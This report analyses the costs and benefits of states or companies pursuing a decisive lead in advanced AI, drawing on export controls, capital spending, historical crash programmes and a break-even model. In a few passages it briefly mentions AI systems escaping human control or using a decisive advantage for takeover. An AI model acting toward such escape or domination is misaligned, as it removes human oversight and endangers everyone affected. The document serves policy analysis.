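# Costs and benefits of pursuing a decisive lead in advanced AI

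## What a decisive lead is and what it is weighed against

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advantage so large that rivals can no longer contest the position of the state or company that holds it. "Pursuit" here means spending more, sharing less and shutting rivals out more than profit or ordinary defence requires. The alternative is to invest in AI, sell it, buy from others what they make better, and live in a world where several powers have it.

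American politics currently leans towards pursuing a decisive lead. The Trump administration called its AI action plan of July 2025 "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), which disputes the plan's premise, describes it as a contest with one finish line and one victor. A year after the plan, Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reported that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were worried about China narrowing the American lead. Such talk leaves open the questions Bauschard (2026) raised in *The Race to What?*: a lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?

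### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the economically valuable work that people do. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, while *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a drop-in replacement for any remote worker. The difference between "most" and "all" matters because any work that still needs people can hold back everything that depends on it.

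The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gave this debate much of its vocabulary, uses the word for any intellect that far outdoes humans in nearly every field. The political scientist James Fearon objects that a phrase like "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is "more of a placeholder than a definition". He would rather ask what such a system could not do (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025).

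The term decisive strategic advantage (DSA) also comes from Bostrom's book. An actor has a DSA when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. A state that could devastate every rival but would be devastated in return does not have a DSA.

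Tobias Sytsma, of the American research organisation RAND, introduced the term decisive economic advantage (DEA) for a lead that grows through economic feedback. Better AI earns more money, which buys more hardware, and wider use improves the AI further. The leader has a DEA once this feedback widens the gap so far that, barring a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower can restore the balance on a timescale that matters. A DEA may follow from a DSA, but Sytsma thinks it could also grow out of a modest head start. This report uses "decisive lead" for both.

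A multipolar equilibrium is a stable situation in which several powers hold advanced AI, none can dominate, and each does best by continuing to invest and trade. The last condition is hard to meet, and the equilibrium fails if one power would gain by breaking away or if weapons outpace defences. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a coordinated halt to frontier AI development, are pessimistic because they expect AI-enabled attack to beat defence in fields such as biological weapons. If they are right, a multipolar world is a much worse alternative to pursuing a decisive lead than its advocates suppose.

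### Being ahead, pursuing a decisive lead, and using one

A company with the best AI model has a lead, but a competitor's next release may end it. The company may have gained that lead through ordinary commerce, without trying to shut out competitors. According to CNAS, even sole possession of AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and for some purposes doing so might fail or cost more than other means.

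Pursuing a decisive lead means trying to turn being ahead into a permanent advantage, and the attempt can fail at several points. According to Barnett and Scher, a hypothetical US government project to build superintelligence would have to keep its lead, avoid war, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, avoid building systems that escape human control, prevent a power grab at home, and convert better AI into a decisive advantage. A project could manage everything but the last and still be ahead without having a decisive advantage.

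Having a decisive lead is different from using it. Sytsma defines a DEA as a capacity for dominance, whatever the holder intends to do with it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks humans have reasons not to use such an advantage that an artificial system would lack. For example, people are wary of betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. The value of winning therefore depends on what the winner does next. Rivals have to decide how to respond when they can only partly observe the holder's capacity and must guess at its intentions.

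The gains and risks also depend on who is pursuing the lead. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A company is competing for a market that nobody else can enter. Anthropic, an AI developer, said in a pitch deck that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote this line in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* as an example of the belief that leads become permanent. But a company is subject to a government that can tax, regulate or seize what it builds, even if private labs increasingly rival states in power and reach, as Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power*. And if a company's system causes a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on other people, so a company weighing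 its own gains and losses will tend to understate the risk.

A state wants security as well as income, and its rivals can respond with embargoes, sabotage or force. A bloc of allies has a third set of problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes his case for democracies in general. Semafor's summary of one of his essays says they must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Members of a bloc can keep trading with each other, which makes pursuit cheaper than it would be for one country alone. But they also have to agree on who holds the models, and allies without them have reason to ask what their share of a decisive lead would be.

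### The case for pursuit

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strong version of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His premise is an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up enormously. The leading country would then have the equivalent of billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones. They might make a century of military progress in less than a decade if they worked on weapons. If the explosion is fast, Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

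Aschenbrenner illustrates a decisive lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was dug in and at least as large as the American-led coalition's force, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could produce a similar mismatch, even against nuclear-armed rivals. He expects that better sensors would find their submarines, tiny drones would sabotage their launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

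The Gulf War is a limited analogy because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition won with equipment it had already built, issued and trained on, whereas a lead in AI is at first a lead in designs. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a brilliant scheme for drone swarms still needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. He also doubts that AGI would free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner responds to the first point that superhuman hacking or a limited number of drones might suffice before any broad build-up, which is possible, but the Gulf War is not evidence for it.

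Aschenbrenner also argues that it matters who wins. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that always obey, preventing the coups and revolts that have kept past dictatorships from lasting forever. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still experiment and correct its mistakes. His argument therefore does not depend on American values being superior. It is a good argument against an authoritarian monopoly, but it also applies to other monopolies. Amadori and colleagues warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence inside a democracy could escape its checks and balances.

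He also doesn't think restraint would keep America safely ahead. He expects China to make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States can, and steal the key algorithms unless the laboratories tighten their security. He thinks a treaty would be unstable, because if a few months' lead were enough to win, the temptation to run a secret crash programme would be too strong. A comfortable lead would make development safer. A leader two years ahead could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, which a leader two months ahead could not do. But the rival would catch up during the pause, so the leader cannot use all of its lead both as a safety margin and as a route to dominance.

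Aschenbrenner proposes that once an American victory is clear, the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and in return they would accept rules against proliferation. He argues that no one can reach a stable arrangement of this kind without first being able to dictate it.

Opponents of pursuit reply that leads erode. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short companion piece to Sytsma's report of the same name, notes that Britain lost its monopoly of machinery and America its dominance in semiconductors. It also cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls. But the piece warns that rivals' best models may become equally capable while their incomes diverge. The historical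 argument also has a gap, because a lead that eventually erodes may still last long enough to use.

They also argue that most of what AI promises an economy consists of goods and services, such as medicines, software and cheaper manufactures, which a country can buy from whoever makes them or get in exchange for its own specialities. On this view, dominance adds only safety from coercion and power over others, which trade cannot supply. That gain has to be weighed against the dangers of the race itself, which Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, count as a serious national security risk for the United States.

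### The comparison

Both cases fit into one calculation. Pursuit has an expected value of

$$pW + (1 - p)L - C - R$$

and investing and trading has a value of $T$. Every term belongs to the same actor and uses the same unit, whether that is money or some broader measure of welfare.

- $p$ is the chance that pursuit ends in a decisive lead. The chance of being ahead at some point is usually higher.
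- $W$ is the value to the actor of the world in which it has won, including whatever trade survives and whatever it does with its position.
- $L$ is the value of having tried and failed. That could mean parity with a rival who now trusts the actor less, or the rival's own victory.
- $C$ is the cost of the attempt: the money, the sales forgone through secrecy, the lost trade.
- $R$ is the expected loss from accident and war. It covers only the risk that pursuit adds, because an actor that invests and trades builds powerful AI too and runs some risk in any case.
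- $T$ is the value of investing and trading, and it is an expected value as well. It has to allow for the possibility that somebody else pursues a decisive lead and gets it.

Pursuit is the better course when $pW + (1 - p)L - C - R > T$. Gathering the terms in $p$ gives $p(W - L) > T + C + R - L$. As long as winning is better than failing, both sides can be divided by $W - L$, and the break-even probability is

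$$p^* = \frac{T + C + R - L}{W - L}$$

The numerator is what the actor loses, compared with trading, if it tries and fails. The denominator is how much better success is than failure. The chance of success affects the choice only between two extremes. When $T + C + R$ exceeds $W$, even certain success would leave the actor worse off than trading. When $L - C - R$ exceeds $T$, trying is better than trading even if the attempt is sure to fail.

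With everything else fixed, a lower $L$ raises the break-even probability, because it makes a failed attempt worse. People often cite the horror of defeat as a reason to race, but it is one only to the extent that defeat also threatens those who stay out, which would lower $T$. Aschenbrenner's fear of an authoritarian victory is therefore mainly a claim about $T$, because he thinks a democracy that merely invests and trades is likely to end up under somebody else's decisive lead.

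The terms are also linked. A faster programme may raise $p$, $C$ and $R$ at once, and a rival's response may lower $p$ while raising $R$, so the values have to describe a particular plan. If the terms are measured in money, a cautious actor, one who would refuse an even bet with everything at stake, will want $p$ to be higher than $p^*$.

In a related RAND model, states decide whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of moving first against the perceived risks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would confer a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the US government's normal procedures. Their belief was enough to make them favor this response, even though nobody had shown them that $p$ or $W$ was high.

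Prestige would count as an extra benefit of pursuing a lead, and so would spillovers, the benefits of research that go to someone other than the project that paid for it. Either would reduce the numerator of the fraction and lower the break-even probability, provided that ordinary investment would not have produced the same benefit. A government may count spillovers to its whole economy, but a company has little reason to.

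Amadori and colleagues sort expert views on AI's future into three doctrines, which differ over which term is largest. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else, so $W$ is far larger than $L$. Proponents of the extinction doctrine expect much the same pace of progress but think humanity will lose control of the result, which makes $R$ enormous whoever comes first. Barnett and Scher accordingly regard an American and a Chinese superintelligence as similarly bad outcomes. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning states or markets. On this view, $W$ is not far above $T$, and the race is an ordinary technological one.

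Amadori and colleagues admit that the boundaries are loose. When describing the replacement doctrine, they cite Amodei's optimistic essay on AI's benefits. But he has also written of turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Someone with these views has both a high $W$ and a high $R$, and cannot tell from either one alone whether pursuit is worth it.

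## What the pursuit costs

The cost of pursuit, $C$, is much smaller than the headline figures for AI spending. Companies would build most of the same data centres even if nobody were racing, because they expect to rent out the computing power, sell subscriptions and place advertisements better. An actor that only invests and trades pays for those data centres too, so $C$ includes only the additional cost of pursuing a lead.

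### How much of the spending is extra

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Amazon's share is $220 billion, and Google's may reach $205 billion. The total is nearly three times what it was two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

Some of the companies are now spending more than their businesses bring in. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that third-quarter free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft's was $18.6 billion. It adds that the rating agency S&P expects six large builders of data centres to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029. S&P is also watching their long-term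 contracts, which work much like debt and would make it hard to stop spending quickly. Investors have noticed, and Meta's shares fell 7 per cent after its results, although the company still holds over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

Negative cash flow doesn't show that a company is racing, because companies pay for data centres before earning revenue from them. These companies also have plenty of customers. In the same quarter, cloud revenue grew by 39 per cent at Amazon, 48 per cent at Microsoft and 103 per cent at Google, and Microsoft had $677 billion in signed contracts that it had not yet fulfilled.

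One way to estimate the extra spending is to calculate how much the expected profits would justify and attribute the rest to the race. Suppose that equipment costing $730 billion earns money for five years, and that investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. The equipment must then earn about $193 billion a year after running costs. If a sober forecast is only $150 billion a year, profit justifies about $570 billion of the spending, and the other $160 billion needs another explanation. But if the equipment lasts seven years, the same $150 billion a year justifies the whole $730 billion, leaving no extra to explain. Nobody yet knows how long today's AI chips will be worth running, so the estimate could vary widely. This method also wrongly attributes to the race any spending caused by over-optimism about profits.

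Another way is to look at why plans change. The four companies' combined guidance was a little over $640 billion in January and had risen by roughly $80–100 billion by July. One could compare the dates of such increases with the dates of customers' orders and rivals' model releases. An increase that follows orders is ordinary commerce, but one that follows a rival's release is harder to interpret, because the company may only be defending its existing business.

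Unlike the other three, Meta doesn't rent out computing power. Its return so far has come from more effective advertising, according to 王, while it continues to spend on research into agents and superintelligence. That research spending is more likely to be driven by the race for a lead in AI than spending on data centers whose customers have already signed contracts.

None of these methods works well for a company that thinks a short lead will shut its competitors out for good, as Anthropic's pitch deck suggested, because the same spending serves both profit and the pursuit of a decisive lead. The answer also depends on whose costs $C$ includes. Shareholders and lenders pay for the data centres, so a US government that wanted a decisive lead would get much of the hardware without buying it. Its own costs would be subsidies, security and lost trade.

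### What crash programmes have cost before

The US government has twice paid directly for a technological race. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the atomic bomb and Moon landing programs with the energy research that followed the 1973 oil shock.

| Programme | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Duration | Share of GDP in peak year | Share of federal spending in peak year |
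|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 years | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 years | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Energy research | $118 billion | 35 years | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Estimates of Apollo's cost depend on what they include. NASA's own total was $19.4 billion in the dollars of the time. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts it at $25.8 billion including ground facilities, salaries and overheads, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Spending peaked at about $42 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, according to the Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. Dreier calculates in *A new accounting for Apollo* that a programme taking the same share of the 2019 economy would have cost $641 billion.

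The American economy is now worth roughly $32 trillion a year, so a government programme of Manhattan or Apollo size, at 0.4 per cent of the economy, would cost about $130 billion. The four companies' capital plans already equal about 2.3 per cent, though some of that money goes abroad. Adding the programme would raise the total by less than a fifth. This helps the case for pursuit, since the direct expense would hardly stop a determined superpower.

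A programme to gain a decisive lead in AI may cost far more than its first budget. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, some 15 times the original estimate of about $148 million. Its managers didn't know which bomb fuel they could produce in time, so they built plants for both uranium and plutonium. Managers in a hurry have good reason to pay for that kind of duplication, because trying one route after the other takes too long.

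Both programmes also had an end point. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA wrote that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no money for the following year. The pursuit of a decisive lead has no such end point unless the leader uses the lead to do something irreversible, and until then the leader has to keep spending to stay ahead. The energy research may be the better comparison in this respect. It had several goals at once and depended on private customers. Its peak share of GDP was only a quarter of Apollo's, but it cost more in total.

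### Keeping secrets

A lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, so pursuing one requires security good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Beyond the protection any AI company has against criminals and competitors, this means vetting staff, cutting research networks off from the internet, checking hardware brought into the building and letting each researcher see only part of the work. Guards and buildings are cheap compared with a data centre. The bigger drawback is probably that research slows down when people can't talk freely or use outside tools.

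Suppose these measures slow research by a tenth, so that the leader loses about five weeks of progress a year. A successful theft might wipe out its whole clock-time lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. If that lead is three months, the measures are worthwhile only if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by about 40 percentage points. If the lead is a year, 10 points are enough. Strict security therefore makes more sense for a project that is far ahead than for one that is barely ahead. The lost time doesn't appear in any budget, and in the break-even formula it lowers the chance of success, $p$, more than it raises $C$.

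Secrecy also makes it harder to control spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the Manhattan Project or visiting its sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department nearly unlimited funding for work they knew almost nothing about.

### Sales forgone

Pursuit also means refusing to sell rivals what might help them catch up. The cost is easiest to see at Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips. In its latest quarter, it shipped $2.4 billion worth of its Hopper data-centre products, which are not its newest, to China (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that it would stop these shipments and that its forecast included no revenue from them (Caixin,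 2026, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*). Washington had approved the exports, according to the headline of Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, so the halt was not simply the result of a refused licence.

At the last quarter's rate, Nvidia is giving up about $9.6 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of that revenue in the quarter, 110 per cent more than a year before. The loss may be smaller, because when chips are scarce Nvidia can use the same factory capacity to supply other customers. But it may also be larger, because the estimate is based on the $2.4 billion Nvidia sold under restrictions, and Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more chips, and better ones, in an open market.

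Some of those customers may never come back. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst, told Tao and Chi that he expects Nvidia to face tougher competition in China even if Washington later relaxes its rules, because developers will have adapted their software to domestic chips. The interview ran in a state-run newspaper with an interest in promoting that view, but adapting software to different chips is expensive, so a customer who has done it once has less reason to switch back.

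The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the total far higher, saying that the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no breakdown. At $9.6 billion a year, Nvidia alone would take more than ten years to lose $100 billion, so the estimate can be right only if unrestricted sales would have been several times larger or other companies have also lost heavily.

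The controls are also spreading to trade with third countries. Chinese companies have been training models on advanced chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, and a US rule of November 2026 is meant to stop them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires data centres using advanced chips to get a licence if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Shipments of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences too, unless the buyer is American-owned. Chip makers and data-centre operators may have to check who ultimately uses the computing power, and some honest buyers will look for suppliers with fewer checks. A country also loses growth by keeping its innovations to itself, and that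 loss could be larger than the cost of these controls.

### Retaliation and duplicate supply chains

China has responded by limiting exports of minerals that are hard to get elsewhere. It placed controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them that October (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The October rules even covered goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare earths. China suspended those rules for a year after trade talks with Washington, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

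China's April controls are still in force. Exporters need a separate licence for each sale of seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has suspended some of its limits on exporting other critical minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

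While the truce holds, China's retaliation mainly causes delays, stockpiling and uncertainty for the United States. The larger cost is the risk that China, which refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, will cut off supplies. As an invented example, a one-in-five chance each year of a cut-off that cost 0.5 per cent of American output would mean an expected loss of about $32 billion a year. The risk could therefore cost more than Nvidia's lost sales, even if China never cuts off supplies.

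Not all of this belongs in $C$. The United States was also raising tariffs steeply in April 2025, and China would have some reason to keep control of its minerals even if neither country wanted a decisive lead in AI. The Cairo Review presents the mineral bans as retaliation for US controls, but that only partly explains them.

The obvious defence against an embargo is to build mines and refineries at home or in friendly countries. The Cairo Review predicts that Western countries will have to recreate whole supply chains for rare earths and other critical minerals. The cost is roughly the difference between domestic and import prices on all the minerals the country uses, plus the expense of plants that would stand idle if normal trade resumed. China faces similar costs for chips, where Huawei is trying to rebuild the entire industry at home. This spending should reduce the expected cost of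 retaliation, because an embargo would do less harm to a country with its own refineries.

### If the world splits into blocs

Economists have tried to estimate the cost of going much further and decoupling, which means cutting trade, investment and technology links between rival blocs. In *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, Góes and Bekkers (2022) model a world economy split into two blocs, with no neutral group. They sort countries by how they vote at the United Nations, which puts Europe, Japan, South Korea and Latin America with the United States, and India, Russia and much of South-East Asia with China.

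In the study's harshest scenario, the cost of trade between the blocs rises permanently by about 160 percentage points, and that trade falls by 98 per cent. In a milder one, each bloc raises its tariffs on the other by 32 percentage points. The study compares real income up to 2040 with what it would have been without the split.

Conventional trade models produce low estimates of the losses from a split like this because they treat each country's technology as fixed. Góes and Bekkers assume that companies learn from the goods they import, and learn more from more productive suppliers. A country that loses its best suppliers therefore pays higher prices at once, and its technology improves more slowly afterwards. With this effect included, real income falls by 1 to 8 per cent in regions of the Western bloc (median 4 per cent) and by 8 to 12 per cent in regions of the Eastern bloc (median 10.5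 per cent).

Poorer countries outside the race lose the most. India loses 1 to 2 per cent from costlier trade alone, but 7 to 10 per cent from slower learning. Russia loses little from slower learning because it starts out richer and buys relatively few components from the West. Latin America loses two to two and a half times as much if it joins the Eastern bloc as it does if it stays in the Western one. Most of the West's loss comes from costlier trade, and its rate of innovation changes little.

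A split confined to electronics is more like the current dispute over chips, and it costs 0.4 to 1.9 per cent of real income, depending on the region. Even 0.4 per cent of the American economy is about $130 billion, as much as a new Apollo programme would cost in its peak year. That $130 billion is more than 13 times Nvidia's current loss, because a split in electronics hurts everyone who buys the products or uses them in production.

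The model assumes that ideas spread through traded goods, but AI know-how also spreads through research papers, downloadable models, people who change jobs, and theft. The model therefore probably overstates how far a trade split would hold back Chinese AI. It may also understate the West's loss, because it assumes Western companies have little to learn from the East, although China now leads the world in industries such as batteries. A neutral group of countries trading with both sides would reduce the damage.

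Decoupling could have political benefits that a trade model leaves out. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) add to such a model a diplomatic game in which rival countries negotiate to avoid war. They find that America's growing dependence on Chinese products and markets has made disputes with China more costly for the United States, so using tariffs to reduce that dependence may strengthen its position. But they also find a security dilemma, in which reducing trade may make a dispute less costly but war more likely, because countries that trade less have less to lose from fighting.

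### Does the rival pay more?

Supporters of export controls reply that the controls cost the leader little and the rival a great deal. The claim about the leader is fairly convincing for chips alone. Nvidia more than doubled its revenue in the year to its latest quarter while selling little to China. The model by Góes and Bekkers also supports the argument, since the Eastern bloc loses a much larger share of its income than the Western bloc. The dollar losses differ by less than the percentages suggest, because the Western bloc has the larger economy.

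There is also evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies, which would hardly have gone to data centres abroad for American chips if domestic ones had been as good. The November rule will hurt companies that use these data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Even Xiang, who wants China to rely on its own chips, told Tao and Chi that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware.

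But the trade in rented computing power is also evidence that the controls were easy to get around. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop this. The rule took effect on 19 November, too recently for anyone to know whether it works. The Cairo Review also points to DeepSeek's success despite the controls. Xiang adds that "many inference tasks don't need high-end chips at all" (inference is the everyday running of a finished model). Every Chinese company that turns to domestic chips for this work gives Huawei and other local suppliers money to improve their chips.

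China's losses don't reduce the cost of pursuit to the United States. They help only by raising $p$, and only if they slow China's AI more than America's. The claim that controls cost the leader little is therefore plausible for restrictions on a few kinds of chip, but much less plausible if China cuts off rare earths or the dispute grows into a general split between blocs.

Adding up the rows in the table would count some losses twice, because a decoupling estimate already includes lost sales and much of the cost of duplicate supply chains.

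| Cost item | Size | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra private investment | An unknown share of $720–740 billion in 2026; each tenth is about $73 billion | The total is well documented; the share owed to the race is guesswork |
| State crash programme | About $130 billion a year at the peak, if it matches the Manhattan Project or Apollo | The historical shares are solid; a new programme could differ greatly |
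| Security against a state | About five weeks of progress a year if research slows by a tenth, plus guards, vetting and buildings | Very uncertain; the slowdown is an assumption |
| Chip sales to China | About $9.6 billion a year for Nvidia at its last quarterly rate | The sales are reported; the net loss and its cause are uncertain |
| Retaliation over minerals | Limited while the truce lasts; possibly tens of billions of dollars a year in expected losses | Very uncertain; key suspensions end in January 2027 |
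| Duplicate supply chains | No reliable total | The need is clear; the cost depends on how much a country replaces |
| Decoupling in electronics | 0.4–1.9% of real income, depending on the region | One model, with strong assumptions |
| Full decoupling | 1–8% of real income in the West, 8–12% in the East | The same model; a limiting case and not a forecast |

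## Keeping innovations secret or selling them

A project that leads in AI can sell or publish its discoveries, or keep them secret for its own use. If it sells or publishes them, rivals learn from them, but sales pay for more chips and staff, and other companies have a reason to work with the project. If it keeps them secret, rivals have to make the same discoveries themselves, and the project has to find its money elsewhere. Secrecy adds lost sales to $C$ in the hope of raising $p$, the chance of a decisive lead, but it can also lower $p$ because lost sales mean fewer chips.

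### The case for hoarding

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI improves gradually. He assumed for the sake of argument that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and still saw a chance of at least 30 per cent that one project would become able to take over the world. Many people who expect gradual improvement think no single project could gain such a lead, because it would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined.

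Kokotajlo starts by imagining wars between different eras. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and at 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. Nobody can check how such wars would have gone, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. He also relies heavily on ships and aircraft, though conquering the world takes more than defeating its navies.

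He then uses a toy model to show how a project could get that far ahead. Each project makes innovations at its own rate and either publishes or hoards each one. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own hoard, so the one with the largest hoard has the most innovations to use.

Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has 100 secret ideas while the runner-up has 60. Each year the rest of the world publishes 200 ideas, the leader adds 12 secret ones, and the runner-up adds 10. After five years the leader can use 2,160 ideas and the runner-up 2,110, so the lead has grown from 40 ideas to 50, even though the leader makes only about a twentieth of the world's discoveries. If having more ideas also speeds up research, the lead grows faster.

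The model depends on the leader keeping its innovations secret. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to increase only a little even if research becomes 10 to 100 times faster, because people and institutions will be much the same as now. The leader could then build up a lead of a few months or years before many of its innovations leaked. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

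Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad during the Industrial Revolution and failed. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled artisans from 1719 and the export of textile machinery from 1774, and it did not fully lift the machinery ban until 1843. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to America with the designs in his head. Within a few years he was running a mill in Rhode Island. Kokotajlo explains the failure by arguing that a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project. A laboratory has fewer people to watch, but a researcher who changes employers can still take its innovations along, as Slater did.

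### The case for trading

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose description of the future Kokotajlo had borrowed, objected in the comments on the post. He thought the toy model was wrong because companies constantly use each other's private innovations by paying for them. A project that refuses to sell its own has less money to buy other companies' innovations, or the chips, electricity and data centres it needs from the rest of the economy however many secrets it has. Christiano thought AI progress depended more on such inputs than on a few brilliant people talking to each other. AI companies could get by without trading in 2019 because they had little of value to sell, but once they had valuable innovations, he expected the companies that traded them to grow far faster than those that hoarded them.

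Kokotajlo replied that hoarding only has to work for a few years. Investors and parent companies had already tolerated years of losses at companies such as DeepMind, and he expected them to be more generous to a project that seemed close to human-level AI. But in an economy growing as fast as he assumed, people who can afford the leading project one year may be poor compared with those funding its competitors a few years later. Kokotajlo accepted that this would shrink a hoarder's lead. He suggested that a government could tax the whole AI industry to fund a secret project, whose budget would grow along with everyone else's.

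Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do it. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large share of the world's spending, and by then it would be more like a coalition of states than a company.

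This concession is important because it means a state could be much more likely to succeed than a company. But a state that funds its secret project through taxes still depends on trade, because the companies it taxes need sales. If it also forces those companies to keep their innovations to themselves, its tax revenue will fall.

The leader Kokotajlo describes benefits from everything that other projects publish, but those projects could shut it out by sharing only among themselves. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be hard to organise, because research results pass between a few people in conversation and are harder to embargo than goods. He assumes that AI progress comes mainly from a few talented people, which Christiano disputed. If progress depends mostly on computing power, a coalition could refuse to sell chips to the leader.

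A project can also sell the use of an innovation without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading American AI companies now charge for access to their models but keep the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on their own computers. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), software work helped take Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. If Anthropic had used its models only in house, investors would have had to supply that money every year.

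### How long a head start lasts

A simple calculation shows how quickly trade can make up for a late start. Suppose a seller's computing power grows by 100 per cent a year because it reinvests its revenue, while a hoarder's grows by 30 per cent. If the hoarder starts with $k$ times as much computing power as the seller, the seller catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln(2/1.3)}$$

years. A hoarder that starts with 1.5 times the seller's computing power loses its lead in about 11 months. One that starts with four times as much keeps it for about 3.2 years. The result is sensitive to the growth rates:

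| Seller's growth per year | Hoarder's growth per year | Lead lasts, starting at 1.5 times | Lead lasts, starting at 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 11 months | 3.2 years |
| 100% | 70% | 2.5 years | 8.5 years |
| 150% | 30% | 7 months | 2.1 years |
| 100% | 100% | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

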